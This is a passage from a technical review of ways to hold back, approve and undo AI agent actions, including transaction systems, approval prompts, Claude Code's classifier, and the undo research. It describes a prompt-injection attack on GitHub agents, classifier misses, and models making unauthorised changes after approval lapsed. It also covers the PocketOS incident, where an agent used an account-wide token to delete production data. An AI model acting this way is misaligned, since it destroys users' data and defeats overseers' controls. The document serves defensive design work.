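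The unprotected agent took 25.6 seconds per workflow on average. With Cordon and every request approved, it took 31.4 seconds, or 22.7% longer. When all of Cordon's risky requests were rejected, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, Cordon was about a quarter faster than the unprotected agent in every setting. The researchers attribute much of that saving to cutting unsafe runs short, so harmless tasks would not benefit in the same way. Judging by these figures, an approval took only about 12 seconds, and a busy engineer could take far longer.

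### Atomix and the order of release

Atomix also groups calls into transactions, but Mohammadi and colleagues designed it mainly to handle failing tools and agents that interfere with each other. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that declares which resources a call touches and what class of effect it has. The class determines when the tool runs.

| Class of effect | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent receives | If the transaction aborts |
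|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | A hotel reservation | At once | The real reply | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Bufferable | A write to a local file | At commit | A notice that the change is staged | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible | A confirmation email | At commit | "Queued" | Atomix discards the email |

Atomix holds back only some effects. It lets the agent make a reservation immediately because the next step may need the real confirmation, but other people can then see and act on the booking before the transaction commits.

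Before anything can commit, the program that runs the agents has to seal the transaction, which means declaring that no more calls will join it. Atomix then makes sure that no earlier work on the same resources is unfinished. Each transaction has a number that gives its place in the order, and each resource has a counter called a frontier. The program raises a resource's frontier to e only after every transaction numbered below e has finished with that resource. A transaction numbered e may commit only when

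frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it has read or may change.

Suppose the outage agent's transaction is number 7, and transaction 5 belongs to another agent that is merging duplicate records in the same order table. The frontier for that table cannot reach 7 until transaction 5 finishes, so the outage agent's message stays in the queue. If transaction 5 changed anything that the outage agent had read, Atomix aborts transaction 7 and retries it with current data. Because each resource has its own frontier, agents working on other tables don't have to wait.

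### How Atomix compares with older methods

In one experiment, the researchers gave each method 500 emails that it should not send, for reasons such as a failed tool, a timed-out request, changed data or a plan that had lost to an alternative. In another, a GPT-4.1 agent worked through 30 retail tasks from τ-bench while the researchers made individual calls fail with a probability of 30%. A clean success meant finishing the task without leaving duplicate or half-finished effects.

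| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Clean success under frequent faults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 57 |
| Checkpoint replay, which restores saved state and repeats the steps | 200 | 53 |
| Sagas | 400 | 7 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, which reserves first and confirms later | 0 | 3 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 | 3 |
| No transactions | 500 | 0 |

Atomix sent no invalid emails, but it still sent all 500 valid ones in a matching test, as did the other five methods. Two older methods also sent no invalid emails once the researchers had written the necessary code for the email tool, so the result supports holding emails in general more than it supports Atomix. Atomix's advantage here is convenience, since its adapters need about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with roughly 30 and 50 for the other two.

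Atomix and checkpoint replay had nearly the same rate of clean success. They differed by one task out of 30, and were also statistically tied in a larger comparison with fewer faults. The other methods did not score so low on every kind of work. On website tasks with the same fault rate, locks with a log and rollback reached 48%, against 57% for Atomix. The researchers tested their own versions of the rival methods, and finished products might do better.

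Checkpoint replay does worse than Atomix when agents compete and some effects are irreversible. In a simulated test with four agents, two contested orders and frequent faults, 65% of runs with Atomix had no errors, compared with 25% for checkpoint replay. Checkpoint replay can send a confirmation twice when it repeats a step. Try-confirm-cancel and two other methods scored 62% or 63%, again too close to Atomix's score to distinguish them from it.

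### What the final check needs to know

Holding effects back leaves time to check them, but the check has to be added separately. Atomix on its own controls when effects are released, not whether they make sense. It allowed all 22 attempts to commit something invalid, and none after the researchers added a check to the step before commit. In the outage, Atomix without such a check would hold the message until it was time to commit, then still send the key to the whole team.

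Zhang and colleagues built EffectMatch to check the changes that a call actually makes. In their example, an agent has approval to mark an invoice as paid. The update sets off a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically when data change, which creates a notification that nobody approved. The call succeeds, and a check on the call alone would find nothing wrong. EffectMatch runs the update inside a database transaction, leaves the transaction open, and lists every change made so far. It commits the transaction only if the observed changes exactly match the approved ones. Here they don't match, so it rolls back both the payment status and the notification.

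This is more reliable than predicting the changes, because the database has already made them in private and EffectMatch commits that same transaction. It would suit the deletion of old orders in the outage, because the list would show any linked records also removed from other tables before the removals became permanent.

Zhang and colleagues repeated 206 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, leaving out or duplicating some of the writes. EffectMatch committed every correct result and none of the incorrect ones. A simpler method, which discarded the changes whenever a tool reported an error, committed 276 incorrect results out of 1,236. However, EffectMatch could compare each run against the saved result of a correct one. A smaller test on 15 tasks is more convincing because the researchers worked out the approved changes in advance from the request and the business rules. In that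 test, EffectMatch rejected all 144 faulty runs and committed all the correct ones. It typically added about a millisecond on the business tasks.

The hard part is writing A. Business rules determine exactly what should change for an invoice, but nobody can list the correct changes for an outage until someone has found the cause. The engineer could still approve the list of observed changes afterwards, but that replaces an exact comparison with a judgement.

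EffectMatch also locks the database tables it is checking until it commits or rolls back. A lock of a few milliseconds does no harm. But if the deletion waited an hour for the engineer's review, the ordering service could not change the order table during that time, even if someone had got the service running again by other means. Sagas were meant to avoid such long locks.

### A deployed version at GitHub

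GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents on code repositories, holds effects back until the agent finishes. According to GitHub, the agent has read-only permissions, and separate jobs with write permission carry out its requests afterwards. Before those jobs start, another job checks the agent's output for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. GitHub separates the jobs because, by default, everything in one of its automated jobs is trusted equally, so a hijacked agent could read login secrets and contact any server (*Under the hood*, 2026).

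The arrangement suits these tasks because the agent usually works towards a final output, such as a comment or a proposed code change, and rarely needs a reply. It doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the output. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish content or merge code automatically.

Holding back an agent's actions prevents harm only if the check before release detects it. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes an attack, published by the security company Noma in July 2026, in which a public post steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. A queue alone would not stop such an agent from leaking private data, because each comment is posted once it passes the check.

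### When a later step needs the real reply

Holding becomes much harder when an outward action comes in the middle of a task. Suppose the outage agent also has to restart the service and confirm that it works. A system that held every effect until the end would handle the task like this:

| Call | Where the effect waits | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Nowhere, since there is nothing to hold | The real log lines |
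| Edit the configuration | A private copy | Its own edited file |
| Delete 40,000 old records | An open database transaction | A real count of the records |
| Restart the service | A queue | "Queued" |
| Tell the team that the service is back | A queue | "Queued" |

Deferral works for the first three calls but not the fourth, because the agent needs to know whether the service started before it can decide what to do next. Running the restart early wouldn't help, because the deletion has not committed, so the disk is still full and the service would fail again. The check runs only at the end of the task, but the agent cannot properly finish the task until part of it has committed. If the agent carries on anyway, it writes a message about a repair that has not happened.

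The practical answer is to divide the task into two transactions. In the first, the system checks and commits the configuration change and the deletion. In the second, the agent restarts the service, reads the real result and writes its message. This gives less protection, because if the restart shows that the disk was not the cause, the deletion has already been committed and recovery depends on a backup. The system must also carry its record of sources into the second transaction. Otherwise the final check has no record that the agent read a log containing a key, and the original leak returns.

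Designers differ on how much work to check at once. Sun and colleagues use a single round of work, while Cordon uses the whole delegated task. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the smallest unit whose effects must succeed or fail together, which is usually longer than one call but shorter than a long workflow. A larger unit lets the check find more combinations of calls, but the agent is more likely to need a reply that doesn't exist yet.

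Some dependencies are simpler. If the agent opens a support ticket and only has to mention the ticket number in a later message, the system could put a placeholder in the message and fill in the number when it releases the held actions. This works only if the agent can copy the result without interpreting it.

### Wrong labels and other routes

Atomix relies on its adapters to describe each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. A developer could easily mislabel an internal chat tool too. They might class its messages as reversible because the sender can delete them, and Atomix would then send them at once. If a message contained a key, people could read it before the sender deleted the message.

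In a separate test of 200 runs, incomplete resource lists led to 66 conflicts between agents. Lists that were too broad caused none, although they made agents wait for each other more often. A developer who is unsure whether an agent will need a resource should therefore list it.

Cordon and EffectMatch also handle effects that would bypass them. Cordon rejects tools that cannot describe their effects, or records the call as a breach of its boundary. EffectMatch examines the database's configuration and does not start if it finds a route that it can neither observe nor block. That check raised the median time for one database operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. The researchers tested it on five kinds of route, far from all that exist.

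Many outside services cannot hold a change for inspection. For those, EffectMatch can restrict the request beforehand and read the result afterwards. If the result is wrong, EffectMatch stops the steps that depend on it, but the change remains.

### Release across several services

Even when the decision to commit is correct, the release can fail partway. Suppose the outage task ends with two held messages, one to the operations team and one to customers. The system sends the first, and then the email service for customers fails. The team believes customers know about the repair, but customers have heard nothing. The system cannot recall the first message or force the second through.

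Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no layer above the tools can guarantee that both messages go out or neither does. Both services would have to support a shared commit procedure, and ordinary email and web services don't. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which failed. Ordering the effects carefully reduces the damage. If the system commits the deletion before it sends any message about it, a failed deletion cannot leave a false report behind.

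If a system releases a payment and the connection drops before a reply arrives, the system cannot tell whether the payment went through. Sending it again may charge someone twice, while assuming success may leave a bill unpaid. Idempotency keys solve this where the receiving service supports them, but *When AI Agents Commit* notes that they do not ensure that every effect happens exactly once across different kinds of service. Cordon doesn't resend an effect without evidence that the first attempt failed, while EffectMatch marks the result as uncertain and blocks the steps that depend on it. With either system, someone may have to ask the payment provider whether the payment went through.

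## Holding an action for a person or a fixed time

Cordon's queue releases effects when automatic checks pass. A queue can also hold each action until a person approves it, or release it after a set time unless someone objects.

If nobody responds, an action held for approval doesn't run, while an action held for a fixed time runs when that time is up. Suppose the outage agent asks to delete the old records at three in the morning, when the engineer is asleep. If the deletion needs approval, the records will still be there when the engineer wakes up, and the outage will still be going on. If it has a one-hour delay, it runs at four, whether or not the agent chose the right records.

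Approval therefore protects against an absent reviewer, but not against one who clicks "approve" without reading. It also takes more work than a delay, because the reviewer has to answer every request, even harmless ones. With a delay, the reviewer only has to find and cancel the bad actions, but nothing requires them to check for any.

### Approval settings in GitLab and Claude Code

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature of GitLab, a software development platform, that lets administrators choose one of three settings for each agent tool. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking. "Always Ask" pauses the agent and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action and buttons to approve or reject it. If the user rejects the action, the agent may stop or try another approach. "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent.

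By default, GitLab lets tools that only read run freely and requires approval for tools that write or delete. But it also states that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow", which is hard to reconcile with those defaults. An administrator who wants approval for deletions should probably set that rule explicitly. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

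Claude Code puts each call through a series of steps, and their order matters. Anthropic's documentation for developers lists them as follows:

1. Custom checks that the developer has written, which can deny the call
2. Rules that deny particular calls
3. Rules that require approval for particular calls
4. The session's permission mode, which may approve everything that remains
5. Rules that allow particular calls
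6. The developer's own approval function, which can put the request to a person

The deny rules come before the permission mode, so they still apply in the mode that skips prompts. The approval function comes last, so it never receives a call that an earlier step has approved. A developer who puts a safety check in that function and also pre-approves the tool disables the check without getting an error. In the default mode, Claude Code denies a call that needs approval and doesn't get it. Another mode turns every prompt into a denial, which suits an agent that runs overnight.

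These rules don't cover everything a command can do. A rule against writing to a folder stops Claude Code's file tools and some shell commands, but not a script that opens a file there directly.

### How well people judge requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Measuring how carefully they review prompts requires planting a harmful request and counting how many people stop it.

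Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These rates are low enough to be a concern, even though the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product.

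Two other studies found better judgement. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. As with the leaked key in the outage, only the earlier steps show that the request is unsafe. The researchers gave each group of 20 volunteers a different amount of information.

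| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time per decision (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the relevant history linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

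More information helped, but it doubled the time per decision. The benefit of organising the same facts better is less certain. After adjustment, the final version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these out-of-scope actions, but 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

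The reviewers in these two studies probably did better than Anthropic's testers because reviewing was their whole task and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers were working on another task and saw one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones. Developers using an agent are in a similar position, so the 13.6% figure is probably closer to what happens in ordinary use, at least for a command shown without its history.

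Yan also let one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They later approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Yan did not establish why, as the groups differed in several ways and some people joined the rule-setting group without random assignment. The result does show that the protection an "ask" rule gives depends on how people answer the requests.

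Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore be poor evidence that a user wants an action approved automatically in future.

Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear; some reports involved both. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

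### A classifier in place of most prompts

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, for most approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and favours blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about it and can overturn the block.

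The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent's explanations from causing a bad decision and keeps out instructions planted in a web page, but it also removes useful evidence. In the outage, the classifier would receive the engineer's request and the delete command, but not the preview that lists the 40,000 records.

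| Test set | First stage alone (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff: harmless calls blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted: missed | 6.6 | 17.0 |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases.

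After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision returns to a person, or the run ends if no person is available.

In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped only six more. The classifier missed a larger share of the 52 real actions (17%) because they often looked like reasonable ways to solve the user's problem, while the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

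Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The classifier may not account for the whole gap, because people may choose different modes for different work. Auto mode also got a perfect score in a separate test of prompt injection, but this is even weaker evidence because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models with no safeguards.

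Anthropic made auto mode the default for several groups of users in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense if such requests are rare enough for the reviewer to read each one carefully. People reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they consider at least some requests, although they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than plans that are dangerous.

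### When a clock releases the action

Ordinary software already uses timed delays. Some email services hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", in case they want to cancel it. A bank may hold an unusual payment while its staff or the customer check it. Many storage services mark a file as deleted but erase it only days later.

The delay itself prevents nothing. Suppose a person checks the queue every T hours, an action waits for d hours, and the person recognises and cancels a fraction r of harmful actions. If actions arrive at random times, the share of harm that the delay prevents is

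min(1, d/T) × r.

With a 30-second delay and an hourly check, d/T is 1/120, so the delay prevents less than 1% of the harm even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. "Undo send" works for people because the sender is at the keyboard and often notices the error at once. When an agent sends a message at three in the morning, nobody is watching, so a short delay helps little unless another program checks the message. With a 48-hour delay and a daily check, someone always looks in time, and the share of harm prevented depends only on how reliably the reviewer catches harmful actions (r).

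The kind of delay affects r. A queued message causes no symptoms, so the reviewer has to notice the mistake by reading it. If a service takes data out of use at once but delays permanent erasure, a wrong deletion may break something and attract attention while the data can still be restored.

Delays also postpone benefits. In the outage, deleted records that remain recoverable for 48 hours still take up disk space, so the ordering service could stay down for two days. To bring it back sooner, the engineer would have to move the records to another disk or delete them permanently.

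### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met an obstacle and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds the data. Its single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane, as quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database.

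Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent it with the deletion request. The token covered everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, carried them out immediately. The request also made the backups appear to be gone.

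Railway had already received a complaint about this gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for data from before 13 April. An employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard, for which Railway also emails the user a link to restore the data.

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway then extended the 48-hour hold to its programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups too.

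With that hold, Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself instead of depending on Railway to recover the data. He would very likely have done so in time, since his customers needed the system to operate. But the hold would not have stopped the agent from finding the token or using it outside the test environment. A token limited to the test environment would have blocked the deletion request altogether. The hold might not have prevented an outage either, if the volume became unavailable during the wait. A hold on deleting volumes also doesn't cover an agent that connects to the database and deletes its records.

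A hold also has to apply by default. In code Abdelwahab published to explain Railway's delayed deletion, the software deletes a volume immediately if the delay setting is off or certain details, such as the user, are missing. Holding or rejecting the deletion is safer when a detail is missing.

Users need to know that a hold exists. After the change, meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted* described repeating a deletion on Railway because the system reported success but still listed the volume, which was in its 48-hour hold. danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* reported a loss that had not happened. Railway's own agent had only staged the deletion, and the system then discarded it.

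### Approving one action and running another

A person can judge a request correctly and still authorise harm if the software then runs something else. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for such flaws in three agent products, all fixed by their makers. In 12, the approval never covered what ran. For example, one product showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. A user could approve a script, for instance, and the product would still run it after someone had rewritten it.

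Under European payment rules, when a customer approves an online payment, the approval code must be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to exactly the action that runs.

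To meet the second condition, the software stores the complete request before asking for approval, and builds the approval prompt from the stored copy rather than from the agent's description. It also computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes, and attaches the approval to that digest. On release, it runs only the stored request. To change even one argument, the agent has to ask again.

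Circumstances can change after a request is approved, even if the request itself is fixed. Suppose the engineer approves the deletion of 40,000 listed records, then learns that an auditor needs them and withdraws the approval. A check on the records' version numbers would still pass because the records haven't changed, so the software must also check that the approval still stands. It must make both checks in the same indivisible step as the deletion, or the records or the approval could change in between.

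Checking each condition separately can also go wrong. Suppose the engineer approves a deletion when the order table is at version 7. The table then changes to version 8, and the engineer approves a new deletion but soon withdraws that approval. The first approval is still active, so software that looks for any active approval and any current version finds both, and deletes records from version 8 under an approval given for version 7. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires one complete justification, in which the approval covers both the version and the exact action.

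Agents do not reliably make these checks themselves. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and one of these lapsed during the task. With no signal of the lapse, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agents received a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made the change in 1 run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. When they could check the status but only on their own initiative, GPT-5.6 Sol made it in 2 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 22. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes rewriting the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state just before it acts, which may help but still relies on the agent to make the check.

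Enforcing the check in software adds little delay. Santos-Grueiro's system took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer per action than a simpler authorisation check. Enforcement is harder when one service records approvals and another carries out the action, because the approval may lapse while the request travels between them. In that case, the approval service can issue a single-use permit for the exact action, with an expiry time. If the engineer withdraws approval after the service issues the permit, the deletion can still run until the permit expires. A short expiry limits this risk, but a slow or busy system may then fail to use the permit in time, and the engineer has to approve the deletion again.

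## Running first and undoing later: which effects can be taken back

While the deletion waits for the engineer's approval, the ordering service stays down. An alternative is to let the agent act at once, record what it changes and reverse any mistakes afterwards. The agent then gets real results instead of "queued", and people deal only with the actions that went wrong. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had already reversed agents' actions.

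### Checking the result instead of the request

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach in *GoEX*. People usually check an agent's code or command before it runs, but code is hard to understand. Patil and colleagues argued that checking the outcome is often easier, though they accepted that some work, such as an audit report, may still need a check of the process.

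The GoEx software relies on undoing an agent's actions where it can. Where it can't, it limits the possible damage by restricting what the agent can access. For example, a user might risk a pizza going to the wrong address but not let the agent use a bank account.

GoEx can undo a database change in two ways. In the first, a language model writes a command to reverse the original one, and GoEx tests the pair on a small imitation of the database. Other people can keep using the real database, but the reversing command may be wrong. In the second, GoEx leaves the database transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. This is more reliable, but it defers the change instead of undoing it later.

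For calls to web services, GoEx keeps a table of actions and the calls that reverse them. If an action isn't in the table, a language model proposes a reversal, and GoEx records whether it worked. The model may therefore get each new reversal wrong the first time, which could lose irreplaceable data. Developers can avoid this by filling in the table themselves and restricting the agent to the actions in it.

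A sent email cannot be taken back, so GoEx gives the agent credentials only for the services that the user's request mentions. An agent sending an email then cannot access the user's bank, but it can still email the wrong person, which is the mistake Patil and colleagues use to introduce the problem. Taking away the agent's permission to send would prevent this mistake but make the task impossible.

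### Saving the old state

Undoing an action requires a copy of the old state, and the simplest way to get one is to copy everything before each risky action. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025; not the Yan who studied permission policies) tested this method. The software blocks commands on a list of destructive ones and runs read-only commands directly. Before any other command, it copies the agent's workspace, which was about 250 MB in the tests. It restores the copy if the command fails and discards it if the command succeeds.

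In Yan's tests, installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. This is an increase of about 39%, which doesn't match the 14.5% overhead the paper reports. The added delay is under two seconds, which matters little in a long task.

The software restored the workspace after all 20 failures in the tests, but it rolls back only when a command reports a failure. A command that deletes the wrong files usually reports success, and the software then discards the copy that could have restored them.

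Copy-on-write is a faster way to save the old state, because it copies data only when the agent changes them. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a sandbox that works this way:

1. The existing files are in read-only layers, with an empty writable layer on top.
2. When the agent reads a file, the system searches the layers from the top down and returns the first version it finds.
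3. When the agent changes a file, the new version goes into the top layer. The file system copies only the affected 4 KB blocks and shares the rest with the old version.
4. To save a checkpoint, a state the agent can return to, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it.
5. To roll back, DeltaBox returns to the set of layers it recorded at the checkpoint and adds a new empty layer on top.

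Suppose the outage agent's configuration file sets the service to keep data for 90 days. DeltaBox saves a checkpoint, and then the agent changes the setting to 30. The edited file is in the top layer, so the agent reads 30, but the version with 90 still exists below. A rollback stops using the layer that contains 30, so the agent reads 90 again.

DeltaBox also saves the memory of the agent's running process. If it restored only the files, the process might keep using data from a file that no longer exists. In tests on programming tasks, each step changed on average about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files, so saving only the changes avoids a lot of copying.

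DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds on average to save a checkpoint, all of it while the agent was already waiting for its language model, and 1.86 milliseconds to roll back. In the same tests, E2B, a sandbox service that saves a whole virtual machine, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox mainly so that agents could try several approaches and go back when one failed, and they measured its speed, not its effect on safety.

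A service running outside such a sandbox can't use changes made inside it. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "inverse overlay" that writes the new version straight to the real file and keeps the old version in a separate layer. Other programs can use the change immediately, and the user can reverse it much later, as long as there is enough disk space for the old version. This is closer to running first and undoing later than the sandbox is. The paper presents a design but no measurements.

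### Effects outside the sandbox

A checkpoint cannot reverse changes on someone else's computer. Dong and colleagues note that operations such as remote database writes need the service's own transactions, deferred outputs or compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga-like system that uses a log to run the compensating actions in reverse order if the task fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that plans the recovery steps in advance, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems for agents and finds that none removes the need to handle effects that have already reached outside services.

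### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for how far someone can recover from an action and applies them to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Share of tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a record | 62.1 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact old state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | 5.8 |
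| R2, compensable | A further action with a limited, known cost | Booking a room that can be cancelled for a fee | 3.4 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing someone's access rights | 7.3 |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending private data to an outsider | 21.5 |

An effect can be undone exactly only if the old state was recorded in full, the actor already has the authority and means to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the outage agent deletes records that only a database administrator can restore from backup, the deletion fails the second requirement and belongs in R3. A leaked message fails the third, even if the sender can delete it.

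The large R0 class, whose tools change nothing, makes the full set look safer than the tools that do act. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. Only 31 (15%) are in R1, so a policy that let agents act freely whenever exact restoration was possible would cover just those 31.

Whether a call can be undone also depends on its arguments and on where it runs. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a richer editor.

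The ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi made with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review covered all 31 tools that the draft had placed in R1 and kept only one of them there. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count outsiders who might notice a change. The review was not independent, but it suggests that exact undo may be rarer than the draft implies.

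### The effect on approvals

Waghmare and Sufi also built a guard that requires approval before any action in classes R2 to R4. It treats an unfamiliar call as R4. Once the agent has read data, the guard also classifies as R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo and a later version of τ-bench, and counted the calls that each of several rules would have paused. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could link the attack to a particular action. The last row of the table covers a version that assumes the software saves a copy of certain private files, so that the agent can add to them without asking.

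| When the software asks for approval | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Under the guard's rules | 29 | 1,904 |
| Under the guard's rules, with saved copies | 29 | 1,903 |

The guard paused every attack action in this small set, including 11 that the write rule missed. It caught those 11 only because it treated web page requests, whose addresses can carry private data, as possible leaks. When the researchers treated these requests as ordinary reads, the guard caught only 18 attack actions. The improvement therefore came from checking for leaks and provides little evidence about the value of undo.

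The number of requests is a better measure of whether undo reduces waiting. The guard made nine more requests than a rule that covers every write, and both averaged about 1.57 per harmless run. If many writes were easy to reverse, the guard should have made far fewer. Saving copies removed one request from the harmless runs and 14 from those with planted attacks.

Undo may save more approvals in other kinds of work, such as programming, where an agent spends much of its time editing private files. These benchmarks mostly cover messages, bookings and customer service. The recordings all come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and cannot show what an agent would have done after a pause.

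### Undo that erases later work

Restoring a saved state can destroy whatever other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, sometimes had a second person edit it afterwards, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's change. Each result was the same for four versions of the file.

| Second person's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore it only if the file hasn't changed since | Merge the versions |
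|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the second edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the second edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Undoing the agent's work in Git caused a similar problem. The agent saved a commit, which is a recorded set of changes, and a colleague then added another. The command to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file remained on disk. In another test, the same command restored the files after an unfinished merge but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

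In a SQLite database, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table reversed the agent's action but also destroyed the new row. The database now matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only those two states would have counted the undo as a success.

A safer method reverses a value only if nobody has changed it since. For a value x,

restore old(x) only if current(x) = the value the agent wrote.

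In the SQLite tests, this condition allowed the undo when someone had changed a different row and blocked it when they had changed the same row. Each result comes from only two examples, and the edits happened one after another, so the tests did not cover what happens if someone changes a value while the undo is running.

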